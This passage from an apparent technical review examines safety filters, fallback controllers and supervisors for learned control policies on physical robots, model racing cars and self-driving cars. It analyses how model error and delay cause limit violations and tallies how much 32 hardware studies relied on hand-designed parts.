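Both policies completed laps on both tracks, but the one trained in simulation swerved and nearly hit the boundaries. Since the speed was fixed, the lap times mainly measure how straight the car drove. The lap time of 10.1 seconds on the second track may be a misprint, because it implies an average speed of 1.7 m/s, although the group had lowered the speed to 1.5 m/s there. Their text also gives a difference of 1.5 seconds between the policies instead of 2.7.

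The group reports no crashes during supervised training. It does not count the interventions on the car but plots the penalties, which fell sharply after about 400 steps. An untrained policy that steers at random would soon leave a narrow track, so the supervisor must have prevented crashes early in training.

The claim that training on the car bypasses the sim-to-real gap is less well supported. The supervised policy was also faster in simulation, where that gap does not exist, completing the training track in 31.1 seconds against 32.8 for the other policy. Their rewards may also have contributed to the difference. The policy trained in simulation earned reward for progress and completed laps, while the supervised one only had to avoid interventions, which may favour smooth steering. To separate these effects, the group would need to train a policy with the supervisor in simulation and then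 run it on the car. The group also does not report how many policies it trained on the car.

A policy that has learned to avoid interventions can still crash without its supervisor. In simulated tests on a harder track, the policies trained with a supervisor completed 95% of laps without it, compared with 70% for the conventionally trained policies.

### A filter that accounts for speed and grip

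A car's tyres slide at racing speed, and whether the car can take a bend depends on how fast it enters. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built a filter for these conditions on a 1:28-scale car. It works like the predictive filter on the Crazyflie. It plans 60 steering and motor commands for the next 0.75 seconds, and replans 80 times a second. Its model of the car includes speed, rotation and a formula for tyre forces.

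Each plan must end in a region around the centre line in which a simple controller can keep the car on a bend of constant curvature. The group calculated this region using 21 curvatures, the tightest with a radius of 40 cm. They then searched 1,000 times for a state from which the car would leave the region and found none.

The guarantee does not strictly hold where one bend meets the next, because the region shifts there, but Tearle and colleagues consider it adequate in practice. As on the Crazyflie, the limits are soft, so the car can cross a boundary while the filter is on.

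In the first hardware test, a person drove with a joystick and deliberately failed to steer around corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected the steering and motor commands, and the car stayed on the track for the whole lap. In the second, a neural network learned to race by copying an expert controller. At first it tried to cut corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. After a few rounds of training, the filter made almost no major corrections.

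Tearle and colleagues show these results as plotted paths. They give no counts of laps, interventions or boundary violations, and they show no run with the filter off. The network learned by imitation, so the tests are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Still, the filter treats commands the same way regardless of their source, and a driver who aims at the wall is a demanding test. The filter also depended on motion-capture cameras and a laptop, all located off the car.

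*Chronos and CRS* (2022) describes a miniature car and its control software. The software includes a version of the same filter, so other teams can test it without writing the optimiser themselves.

### A better simulator and no filter

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, took the opposite approach to Evans and colleagues by improving the simulator until a policy could race on the real car with no further training. The paper describes no runtime filter or fallback controller that would have stopped the car if the policy had made a mistake.

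The group recorded 36 minutes of expert driving and fitted a model of the car and its tyres to the data. They also modelled the delay in the steering and motor. In their model, the wheels turn at a rate proportional to the difference between the requested and actual angles:

rate of change of steering angle = (requested angle − actual angle) / T

If T is 0.1 seconds, the wheels complete only 63% of a requested turn in the first 0.1 seconds. At 3 m/s, the car travels 30 cm in that time. A policy trained with this delay learns to start steering earlier.

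Training ran on 400 simulated cars in parallel for 120 million steps, equivalent to about 69 days of driving. The reward was progress along the track, with a penalty of 1 for leaving it. The group also varied friction during training, with a standard deviation of 2%. Greater variation made the policy slower but kept it closer to the track. Varying every parameter of the car model gave worse results on both measures than varying friction alone. The group attributes this to the policy's lack of memory, which prevents it from identifying which version of the car it is driving, so it has to drive all of them cautiously.

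They compared the policy with an MPC controller that used the same car model, and with a driver who had finished fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. Each completed 20 laps of a 17 m track on the physical car. The last column multiplies how far the car strayed outside the track by how long it stayed there:

| Controller | Fastest clean lap | Average lap | Off-track error per lap |
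|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.22 cm·s |
| Learned policy, no delay model in training | 6.430 s | 6.785 s | 0.12 cm·s |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 s | 0.08 cm·s |
| Human driver | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 1.97 cm·s |

The learned policy was faster than the human on average, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (t-test, p ≈ 0.001). Its advantage over the MPC controller is much less certain (p ≈ 0.4). Its off-track error was more than twice the MPC controller's but still small at 0.22 cm·s, equivalent, for example, to being about 2 cm outside the boundary for a tenth of a second per lap.

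The most useful safety result is that good performance in simulation did not predict which policy would be safe on the real car, even with a carefully fitted simulator. The successful policy controlled how quickly the wheel speed changed, while another controlled the wheel speed directly and could therefore request sudden jumps. Both performed equally well in simulation, but on the real car the second often left the track by more than 20 cm and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

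### Learning on board at racing speed

In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) also trained on the physical car, but they didn't fix its speed or stop it for learning. One process drove the car while another updated the policy on the same onboard computer. The car exceeded 6.5 m/s, more than three times the speed in the trials by Evans and colleagues.

The policy adjusted the commands of a conventional base controller that followed a planned racing line. It could change the steering by up to 0.15 radians and the speed by between −0.5 and +2 m/s. The best base controller, MAP, already allows for tyre slip. Limiting the corrections keeps an untrained policy close to a controller that works, but an extra 2 m/s can still push the car off the track in a bend.

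Two events switched the policy off during training:

- The centre of the rear axle crossed the track boundary.
- The car's heading differed from that of the racing line by more than a set angle.

The base controller then steered the car back to the line, and learning resumed. The permitted angle grew after each successful lap and shrank after each boundary violation.

This mechanism does not predict whether a command is safe, and one of its triggers is itself a violation. It relied on space between the virtual track boundary and the physical barriers. Hildisch and colleagues suggest adding a model-based filter, such as the one by Tearle and colleagues, to reduce violations during training.

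They trained three policies in each of three conditions, for 20 to 33 minutes each. Each policy then drove until it had completed 20 laps without a violation. All the results come from the physical car:

| Track and tyres | Fastest lap, MAP alone | Fastest lap, with policy | Violations, MAP alone | Violations, each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 m track, high grip | 10.41 s | 9.26 s | 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
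| 41 m track, low grip | 12.93 s | 12.23 s | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 34 m track, high grip | 8.55 s | 7.57 s | 0 | 1, 0, 5 |

The learned corrections clearly made the car faster. The policies had nine violations in addition to 180 clean laps, while MAP had none in 60 laps. If each violation happened on a separate lap, chance could explain this difference (two-sided Fisher test, p ≈ 0.12). Five of the nine violations came from a single policy, and most were slight corner cuts, which would matter more if the boundary were a wall.

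A policy trained without a base controller showed a similar trade-off. After 29 minutes of training, its fastest lap took 12.04 seconds and it had no violations. After 82 minutes, its fastest lap took 9.65 seconds, but it had four violations.

Hildisch and colleagues also moved the three policies from the longer track to the shorter one without retraining. One beat the base controller after a single collision. The other two left the track so often that the group ended the tests. After about 20 more minutes of training on the new track, all three completed their laps, with four violations in total. Even a policy trained on the real car may therefore fail on a new track.

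### Learned policies in full-size cars

Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?* describes an early full-size experiment in which the company Wayve taught a car to follow a lane in 15 to 20 minutes, using images from a single camera. The policy learned from the safety driver's interventions. Like the supervisor on the model car, the driver had to prevent accidents and signal the policy's mistakes. But the driver relied on personal judgement instead of a table of safe states, so the training signal depended on how cautious the driver was. The training time does not show how far the finished policy could drive without help.

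Later designs also put a rule-based policy in the car. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the rule-based policy drives by default. The learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. This reverses the usual safety filter, in which the learned policy acts by default. Developers can therefore use a partly trained policy, but most of the distance driven may provide little evidence about how well it performs.

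The selection rule has the least data in rare situations, which are where the rule-based policy is most likely to struggle. If that policy fails on 1% of its passes through an awkward junction, developers would need about 300 flawless passes by the learned policy to show that it does better, by the same calculation as for the quadruped falls.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. Their method uses data collected while driving, and they describe its improvement as guaranteed, meaning that further training never makes performance worse. This matters because more data can make a learned driving policy worse. But the guarantee is relative to the car's current performance, so a car that handles a rare situation badly could continue to do so without violating the guarantee.

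Such claims about training time and improvement cannot be compared with the lap counts from model cars. A comparison would require the distance driven on the road, the number of takeovers and a record of what the fallback controller did each time.

A recent method measures the danger directly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, calculate a score that they call fear:

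fear = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

An expert controller takes over when fear exceeds a threshold. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold falls when the car's recent motion has differed from the predictions, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar conditions. The learning policy later trains on the expert's actions.

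If β is 0.5, the predicted chance of a violation is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.6, the fear is 0.4. The policy keeps control at the threshold of 0.6 used in familiar conditions, but the expert takes over if poor predictions have lowered the threshold to 0.34.

The uncertainty term can be small even when the situation is unfamiliar. Several networks each predict the next state and the spread of likely errors, and the program averages the spreads. Very different predictions are a sign that the situation is unfamiliar, but the average is still small if each network gives a small spread.

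Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulation, in recorded traffic scenes and in physical tests. The physical tests used a mobile ground robot, so they show that the handover can run on hardware, but not whether it works at the speed and weight of a car.

### What a safety driver hides

A safety driver makes it possible to test an unproven policy on a road, but also makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a car meets 100 situations that would end in a collision if neither the driver nor the safety filter intervened. The driver takes over in 80 of them before the filter activates, and the filter prevents a collision in the other 20. The test records no collisions, but it would have recorded none whether the filter would have prevented all 80 of the earlier collisions or none of them.

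The problem is worse for a filter that interferes as little as possible, because it acts only at the last moment. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 m in the second a driver might need to react, so a careful driver will usually act before finding out whether the filter works.

Takeover counts are an unreliable measure of a policy's safety because they also depend on the driver. A nervous driver may take over when the car is not in danger, and one who has come to trust the system may react too late. If takeovers fall during a trial, the policy may have improved or the driver may have relaxed.

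Researchers can recover some of the information lost when a safety driver takes over. They can record the command the filter would have given at each takeover and simulate what would have happened next, though the result depends on the simulator. On a closed track, they can use soft obstacles and let the driver intervene only after the filter should have acted. They can also switch the filter on and off at random without telling the driver, and compare takeovers per kilometre.

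Without such a comparison, even a long drive without a collision only puts an upper limit on the collision rate of the policy, filter and driver combined. Driving 1,000 km without a collision shows only, with 95% confidence, that this rate is below about one collision every 330 km.

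## Failures from model error and delay

A safety filter must predict what a command will do before the robot executes it. The prediction can be wrong because the model differs from the robot, or because the robot moves during measurement, calculation and communication. Both errors occurred in the hardware tests, but few experiments varied one while keeping everything else fixed, so much of what is known about their effects comes from derivations and simulation.

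### How far a joint can pass its speed limit

The CBF rule for joint speed caps a joint's acceleration at λ × (limit − speed). This keeps the joint below its speed limit only if it accelerates as the model predicts. Muraccioli and colleagues derived the effect of an error of up to δ in the predicted acceleration.

Let h be the limit minus the current speed. In the worst case, the policy always requests the most that the rule permits, and the error always adds to it:

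rate of change of h = −λh − δ

The value of h stops falling when the right-hand side reaches zero, at h = −δ/λ, so the joint can exceed its speed limit by up to δ/λ. At that speed, the filter commands a deceleration of δ, and the error cancels it.

With δ = 5 rad/s² and λ = 20 per second, the excess is 0.25 rad/s, so a joint with a limit of 2 rad/s could reach 2.25 rad/s. The full solution also gives the timing:

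h(t) = h(0) × e^(−λt) − (δ/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

A joint that starts at 1.9 rad/s crosses the limit after about 17 milliseconds.

For position limits, the corresponding excess is δ × 4ζ²/λ². With the same δ and λ and a damping factor ζ of 1, a joint could pass its limit by 0.05 rad, or about 3°.

Raising λ to 100 reduces the speed excess to 0.05 rad/s, but the filter then lets the joint accelerate harder near its limit. An engineer can instead enforce a limit of 1.75 rad/s, which keeps the real joint within 2 rad/s but gives up an eighth of its speed range. Setting that limit requires a value for δ that holds in the robot's worst conditions, such as a hard footfall. The bound also fails if the QP has no solution.

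### Missing mass and foot impacts on the H1

The H1 humanoid differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues added known masses to the model and checked how the joints followed commands at low gains. This brought the model closer to the robot but did not make it exact. They used the same model to train the policy and to run the filter.

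An 8 kg mass weighs about 78 N. If, for illustration, the robot carries it on one leg, with the knee 20 cm from the line of the load, the mass adds about 16 Nm of knee torque that the model does not include. If the joint's effective inertia is 1 kg m², the acceleration error is 16 rad/s². At λ = 20, the joint could exceed its speed limit by 0.8 rad/s.

The group therefore added a momentum observer, a program that estimates the missing torque in three steps:

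1. It calculates the robot's momentum from the measured joint speeds and the model's inertia.
2. It compares this with the momentum that the known torques, plus its current estimate of the missing torque, should have produced.
3. It multiplies the difference by a gain K to get a new estimate.

The estimate combines everything the model leaves out, including ground contact, motor errors and wrong masses. If the missing torque is constant, the estimate reaches 63% of it after 1/K seconds and then approaches the true value. So the observer can correct most of the error from a steady extra load, but it lags behind a sudden one.

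Suppose that K is 50 per second and that a foot impact suddenly adds 30 Nm to a joint with an inertia of 1 kg m². After 10 milliseconds, the estimate is about 12 Nm, which is still 18 Nm too low. If the joint was already at its speed limit and the impact pushes it faster, its speed peaks at 0.33 rad/s above the limit about 31 milliseconds after the impact, then falls. Doubling K would reduce the peak overshoot to 0.20 rad/s, but it would also let more sensor noise into the estimate.

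A further difficulty is that the H1 has no foot force sensors. The observer needs the speed of the robot's body, which another program estimates by assuming that the supporting foot is not moving. That program identifies the supporting foot from the knee torques, which come from the observer. Each estimate therefore depends on the other, and a slipping foot could affect both.

Muraccioli and colleagues write that this lag "likely contributes" to the speed violations that remained on the robot with the filter on, but they did not test it separately from the remaining mass error. They could have added each error in turn to the simulator, where the torque error was otherwise close to zero, and counted the violations.

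*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that the lag from smoothing a signal before applying a CBF can delay braking until the system has crossed the boundary. It proposes smoothing only the part of the calculation that does not depend on the current command, so that the command's effect enters without delay. Even then, the guarantee allows the system to go slightly past the exact boundary.

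### A filter tested with the wrong masses

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, deliberately gave a filter the wrong masses. Their robot was TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall with 33 joints. It has a model-based controller and no learned policy, but its filter has the same problem with model error. For a joint limit, the filter's rule is

joint speed ≤ α × remaining angle − 1/ε

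The final term is added to the standard rule. In the model, it stops the joint 1/(αε) from its limit, leaving a margin for errors. With α = 10 per second and ε = 10, the margin is 0.01 rad. Lowering either setting makes it larger.

The group made every link of the simulated robot 20% heavier without changing the controller's model. Both hands then followed circular paths that passed through the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. A standard CBF filter removed about half of the collisions, and changing its gain did not help. The same was true of a filter that enforced the limit through accelerations, as on the H1. Adding the extra term with ε = 10 removed all collisions for α up to 30. At 35 and above, the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned.

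These results show that an error margin can work where a standard filter fails, but not how many of the collisions the extra mass caused, because every controller in the comparison had the same 20% error. Even if the masses were right, a robot that follows its commands imperfectly would depart from the filter's model.

The model error was smaller on hardware than in simulation. The model's mass was 96 kg and the robot weighed 102 kg, a 6% error. The filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder while the robot balanced on one leg. This shows that the method runs on a real humanoid at 2,000 Hz, but the test was much easier than the simulated one.

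The same problem occurred in flight on the Crazyflie drone, where Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a prediction error more than twice the size their filter allowed for.

### Stopping late

Delay increases a robot's stopping distance. With a 200-millisecond delay, a robot moving at 3 m/s, about the top speed of the quadruped in *Agile But Safe*, travels 0.6 m before it reacts. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 3²/(2 × 5) = 0.9 m to stop, for a total of 1.5 m.

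A filter that ignores the delay would command braking 0.9 m from an obstacle. The robot would cover the first 0.6 m at full speed and have 0.3 m left for braking, so it would hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s. With a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, it would hit at the full 3 m/s.

The distance the robot travels during the delay grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 m during the delay and needs 0.23 m to brake, so the delay accounts for more than half of the stopping distance.

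Delay also limits how far an engineer can raise λ to counter model error. Suppose the filter acts on a joint speed measured τ seconds earlier, and the policy always requests the most that the rule permits. The joint's speed then overshoots its limit when λτ exceeds about 0.37, and swings ever more widely around the limit when λτ exceeds about 1.57. These thresholds correspond to delays of 18 and 79 milliseconds at λ = 20, but only 3.7 and 16 milliseconds at λ = 100.

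### An experiment that varied the delay

Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, compared a filter on the robot with one on a remote computer. They used no learned policy and simulated a three-joint arm that had to reach two points without touching two round obstacles. A remote planner sent commands at 20 Hz over a network with a delay, and a local controller followed them at 200 Hz.

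The local filter checked each command against the latest measurements. The remote filter was part of the planner, which received old measurements and used a model to predict the arm's current state. The group also tested both filters together. The table gives the share of 50 simulated runs in which the arm stayed safe:

| Delay | Local filter | Remote filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, all known to the planner | 98% | 92% | 100% |
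| Up to 150 ms, of which up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 300 ms, all known to the planner | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| Up to 300 ms, of which up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 64% | 100% |

When the group doubled the known delay and changed nothing else, unsafe runs with the remote filter rose from 4 to 14 out of 50 (two-sided Fisher test, p ≈ 0.02). This is good evidence that delay caused failures in the simulated arm. The effect of the unknown part of the delay is less clear, since the difference between 72% and 64% could easily be due to chance.

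In the third test, the planner was given the full 300-millisecond delay and compensated for it, yet more than a quarter of runs were unsafe. Compensating for a delay requires predicting further ahead, and each predicted step adds to the model's error. Suppose that errors neither grow nor shrink from step to step and that the filter lets h fall by at most half at each step. By the formulas of Beger and colleagues, with a delay of 150 milliseconds the remote filter can then tolerate disturbances only about a fifth as large as the local filter can. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the fraction falls to about a tenth.

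*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) also handles delay by predicting the state the system will be in when a delayed command takes effect. The results from the simulated arm show why this prediction needs its own error margin.

However, the local filter acted so late that the arm typically came within 0.02 mm of the filter's boundary, compared with 1 to 5 mm for the remote filter, and the local filter's torque commands changed far more abruptly. The combination kept the remote planner's smoother movements and left the final check to a filter with fresh measurements. On a real arm, the local filter would still have some delay, which this experiment did not vary.

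### Verifying several steps ahead

Some checks take longer than one control step, so the robot needs a safe command to execute while it waits. In the preprint of *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of their filter that plans for this wait. If a check takes L steps, the program simulates three periods:

1. For the first L steps, the robot executes what the previous check approved.
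2. For the next L steps, it executes the task policy.
3. From then on, it executes the fallback controller.

The check succeeds if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance after the second period without falling first. The first period is over by the time the check finishes. If the check succeeds, the task policy runs for the next L steps and another check starts. If it fails, the fallback takes over from exactly the point where the previous check tested it. The arm shield of Thumm and Althoff links its braking movements in a similar way.

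If a check takes 200 milliseconds and each control step takes 20, L is 10. The program then simulates 200 milliseconds of approved motion and 200 of proposed motion, followed by the fallback. The robot never waits for a check, but the filter has to approve longer stretches of motion and will intervene earlier.

The method does not remove the delay in responding to something new. If a person steps out just after a check records the robot's surroundings, that check can still approve another 200 milliseconds of motion. The next check detects the person, but its result arrives almost 400 milliseconds after the person appeared, when a robot moving at 3 m/s would have travelled about 1.2 m. The guarantee holds only if the simulated disturbances include such an event.

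The walking trials give little evidence about this remedy because Nguyen and colleagues set L to 1. The preprint reports an average of 35 checks a second, or about 29 milliseconds each, while the published version reports about 3.5 a second, or about 286 milliseconds each. If the 300 simulated steps cover the three seconds described in the published version, each step lasts 10 milliseconds, which is too short for a check at either rate.

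### Better plans that arrived too late

*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter to correct where a quadruped puts its feet. The robot's policy receives a target position for each foot and sets the joint angles 50 times a second. The filter revises these targets only about three times a second, so it has time to simulate the whole robot.

First, the program simulates the next five footsteps of the original plan. If the robot touches nothing, the plan goes ahead. If it hits an obstacle, the program searches for another plan:

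1. It creates 512 random variations of the footholds.
2. It moves any foothold that is too close to an obstacle, aiming for a clearance of 8 cm.
3. It simulates the robot with each variation and scores the result, with a large penalty for collisions.
4. It averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and starts again from this average.

The program normally repeats the search three times and sends the first foothold to the policy. The main version, replica exchange, runs 20 searches in parallel. Some explore widely while others refine the best plan found so far, and neighbouring searches sometimes swap plans, which helps the program avoid settling on a mediocre one. The penalties are soft, so the method does not guarantee safety.

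Shirwatkar and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Unitree Go2 among cluttered obstacles. The robot kept walking while the computer planned, as it would in reality. These are the averages over ten simulated runs with replica exchange:

| Search iterations | Planning time | Plans with a violation | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
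| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Doubling the iterations from three to six produced better plans but also more collisions. Contacts rose by 60% (t-test, p < 0.001). They also rose with two simpler search methods, from 33.8 to 50.8 and from 29.7 to 49.2, although only the second method produced fewer plans with a violation. The count is of time steps in contact, so one long contact counts many times.

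Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute the increase to stale plans. The third of a second between plans is long enough for three iterations but not six. By the time a plan is ready, the robot has moved away from the position the program used to calculate it. At 0.5 m/s, for example, the robot would move 13 cm during three iterations and 32 cm during six, while the clearance is 8 cm.

With replica exchange, plans improved but collisions increased, which makes delay a convincing explanation. It is still an inference, because no test paused the simulated robot while the computer finished its six iterations. If contacts had fallen below 28.6 in such a test, delay would have been the only plausible cause. The group considers the trade-off fundamental to filters that plan while the robot moves. But their algorithm starts each simulation from the robot's current state, and starting from the state expected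 when the plan is ready, as in multi-step verification, might reduce the problem.

Looking further ahead had a similar effect. Extending the horizon from six footsteps to eight raised planning time from 321 to 797 milliseconds and the robot's time in contact from 29.5 to 40.2 time steps. These figures need some caution because the published tables repeat several results under different settings. For one search method, a contact count of 33.8 with a standard deviation of 6.1 appears for both three iterations and a six-step horizon, although the planning times differ. None of the contact counts for six iterations is repeated.

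Shirwatkar and colleagues attribute most of the contacts that remained at the normal settings to legs that hit obstacles while swinging between safe footholds and to extra steps that the policy took on its own, so delay was not the main cause. They do not give separate counts for the leg swings and the extra steps. A faster computer would not solve this problem, since the filter chooses where a foot should land and leaves the path of the leg to the policy.

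The hardware test used a Go2 connected by cable to an external computer. The filter received the shapes and positions of all obstacles in advance, so the test did not include errors or delays from a camera. The robot stepped between objects on the floor and walked around a box and some poles. Planning took about 200 milliseconds with a six-step horizon and 400 with an eight-step one.

Shirwatkar and colleagues state that all hardware runs were successful and that the robot remained stable even when planning was slow. They report planning times and costs, but not the number of runs or violations. Stability is also a weaker result than safety, because a robot can remain stable while walking onto an obstacle. The longer horizon gave lower planning costs on hardware but led to more contacts in simulation. The hardware test therefore shows that the filter can run on a real robot, but not how many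 collisions it prevented or whether stale plans caused any.

### Timing in autonomous racing

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that developers of racing cars pay too little attention to delay. They divide the sim-to-real gap into three layers:

- **Physical:** tyres, grip and motors that differ from the simulator.
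- **Cyber:** errors and delays in sensing and in estimating the car's position.
- **Execution:** limited computing power and calculations that take longer in some cycles than in others.

Their main claim is that problems in these layers amplify one another. For example, an old position estimate leads to a late steering command, and the car then slides into a state that the tyre model describes poorly. Each error might be harmless alone. Domain randomisation can cover the physical and cyber layers, but in their analysis it does not address the execution layer.

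Maghsoumi and Fallah also warn against judging a system by its average delay. If 99 control cycles take 20 milliseconds each and the hundredth takes 300, the average is under 23 milliseconds. A car at 6.5 m/s travels about 15 cm in that time, but during the slow cycle it travels almost 2 m without a new command. They therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution of delays, or at least the 95th and 99th percentiles.

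Few of the hardware tests meet this standard. Muraccioli and colleagues, for instance, give only the mean and standard deviation of the calculation time, which do not rule out an occasional slow cycle.

Another warning sign is a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than the others on the real car. Czechmanowski and colleagues saw something close to this when two racing policies that were equally good in simulation differed sharply on the real track. Maghsoumi and Fallah suggest finding such weaknesses earlier by adding delay, sensor noise and changes in grip to the simulator in controlled steps, and recording where the car loses control.

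The paper reports no experiments of its own, and its graph of stability collapsing beyond a certain delay is an illustration not based on data. It compares six earlier racing studies, all of which used real cars. Only three of them fully addressed execution timing, and only one analysed the complete system. The paper is useful as a guide to what researchers should measure, but it provides no new evidence of how often delay causes crashes.

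### Which causes have been measured

A measured error and a measured failure in the same test do not establish that one caused the other. The table separates what researchers measured from the cause they gave for it:

| Suspected cause | What the researchers measured | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| H1 mass wrong by more than 8 kg | Mass error and speed violations, on hardware | Inferred |
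| Observer lag at foot impact on the H1 | Speed violations, on hardware | Inferred; Muraccioli and colleagues call it likely |
| TOCABI links 20% too heavy | Collisions with each filter, in simulation | Partly measured; no comparison with correct masses |
| Crazyflie model error above the filter's allowance | Prediction error, on hardware | No violations reported in flight |
| Longer delay to a remote filter | Unsafe runs at each delay, in simulation | Measured by Beger and colleagues |
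| Stale plans in Shield-Loco | Planning times and contacts, in simulation | Inferred, with strong support |
| Swinging legs and extra steps in Shield-Loco | Total contacts, in simulation | Inferred; no separate count |
| Delay of about 40 ms in robot air hockey | Worse play on the real arms than in simulation | Inferred |
| Occasional long delays in racing cars | Nothing new | Argued by Maghsoumi and Fallah |

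## How many results relied on hand-made parts

A robot may avoid a fall because of its learned controller, or because of a controller that an engineer wrote, a threshold that someone adjusted after watching the robot, or cameras around the room. Counting these other parts across the hardware tests gives a rough measure of how much the results depended on learning.

### The coding rule

A study counts if a learned policy or safety filter ran on a physical robot under a stated safety limit, whether the limit applied during training, at run time or both. Each study has one row, even if it used two robots. The count excludes the TOCABI test, which used no learned parts, and Thumm and Althoff's 2022 arm shield, which ran only in simulation.

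Each study was coded on four questions:

- What could take over when the safety layer rejected a command? A fallback is "learned" if training produced it and "hand-designed" if an engineer wrote it or derived it from a model, even if it appears only in the filter's predictions. It is "human" if a person's interventions are part of the reported result. "None, corrects" means that a filter adjusts commands but has no separate controller.
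- Did the researchers set any threshold, gain, margin, penalty weight or ranking by hand? The safety limit itself does not count.
- Did the robot depend on motion capture, on a map or obstacle positions supplied in advance, or on a computer that it did not carry?
- Was the safety rule a temporal-logic formula? No study used one, so the table omits this column.

"Unclear" means the answer could be yes or no, so the true totals may be higher. For example, Muraccioli and colleagues name the processor that ran their filter but do not say whether it was on board the robot.

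| Study and robot | Fallback | Set by hand | External help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangapurwala and colleagues, quadruped | None, policy alone | Penalty weights, reference movements | Unclear |
| Lee and colleagues, wheeled ANYmal | None, policy alone | No, penalty weight left at 1 | Unclear |
| Kim and colleagues, Raibo and Mini-cheetah | None, policy alone | Some constraints, torque coefficient | Unclear |
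| Chane-Sane and colleagues, Solo-12 | None, policy alone | Termination probabilities | Motion capture, known map |
| Yang and colleagues, G1 with CBF-RL | None, policy alone | Reward terms | Unclear |
| Ha and colleagues, Minitaur | None, policy alone | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kicki and colleagues, air-hockey arm | None, policy alone | Unclear | Unclear |
| Czechmanowski and colleagues, model car | None, policy alone | Friction range, off-track penalty | Unclear |
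| Lin and colleagues, Go1 | None, corrects | Corridor settings | Unclear |
| Muraccioli and colleagues, H1 and Gen3 | None, corrects | Gains and safety margins | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues, hexapod | None, corrects | Order of priorities | Unclear |
| Yang and colleagues, G1 with SHIELD | None, corrects | Unclear | Unclear |
| Morton and colleagues, G1 | None, corrects | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shirwatkar and colleagues, Go2 | None, corrects | Clearance, penalties | Known map, off-board computer |
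| Liu and colleagues, arm with ATACOM | None, corrects | Slowing function, speed limit | Unclear |
| Safaoui and colleagues, six Crazyflies | None, corrects | Unclear | Motion capture, known obstacles, off-board computer |
| Qi and colleagues, Crazyflie | None, corrects | Unclear | Motion capture, known obstacles |
| He and colleagues, Go1 | Learned | Training labels, switching threshold | None |
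| *MAGICS*, Go2 | Learned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical arm | Learned | Risk threshold | Unclear |
| Nguyen and colleagues, S40 and Go2 | Learned and hand-designed | Definition of a stable stance | Off-board computer |
| Yang and colleagues, A1 | Hand-designed | Trigger thresholds | Unclear |
| Mao and colleagues, A1 | Hand-designed | Takeover fraction | Unclear |
| Liu and colleagues, competition arms | Hand-designed | Adjustments to each controller | Unclear |
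| Thumm and colleagues, six-joint arm | Hand-designed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, Crazyflie | Hand-designed, in predictions | Error allowance, correction penalty | Motion capture |
| Tearle and colleagues, 1:28-scale car | Hand-designed, in predictions | Unclear | Motion capture, known track, off-board computer |
| Evans and colleagues, F1TENTH car | Hand-designed | Unclear | Known map |
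| Hildisch and colleagues, model car | Hand-designed | Correction limits, takeover angle | Known track |
| Mohnot and colleagues, G1 | Human | Correction penalty | Motion capture |
| Wayve, full-size car | Human | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hu and colleagues, ground robot | Unclear | Weighting and thresholds for "fear" | Unclear |

Of the 32 studies, 17 had no fallback. The policy ran alone in eight of these, and a filter only corrected its commands in the other nine. Nine more studies had a hand-designed fallback, which one of them combined with a learned fallback. Three relied on a learned fallback alone, two relied on a person, and one is unclear.

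In at least 20 studies, the researchers set part of the safety method by hand. At least ten studies relied on external help: six used motion capture, seven had a map, track or obstacle positions in advance, and four used an off-board computer. Only He and colleagues' Go1 robot clearly worked without such help. It is unclear whether the other 21 studies used any.

At least 26 of the 32 studies had a hand-designed or human fallback, a hand-set part, or external help. It is not known whether the other six had any of these.

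The sample is not exhaustive or random. Eighteen of the studies used legged robots, and some research groups appear more than once. The table leaves out *FAITH* and *Winning a Won Game* (2026) because it is unclear what their robots fall back on. *Winning a Won Game* tests a filter on a quadruped jumping a gap.

### No hardware shield from temporal logic

A literature search up to October 2026 found no physical test of a learned policy guarded by a shield synthesised from a temporal-logic formula, though such a test may exist. The original shielding experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues were all simulated. In 2022, Thumm and Althoff observed that many provably safe methods had targeted Atari games, grid worlds and board games, and that these methods cannot be used directly around people because they assume a deterministic environment.

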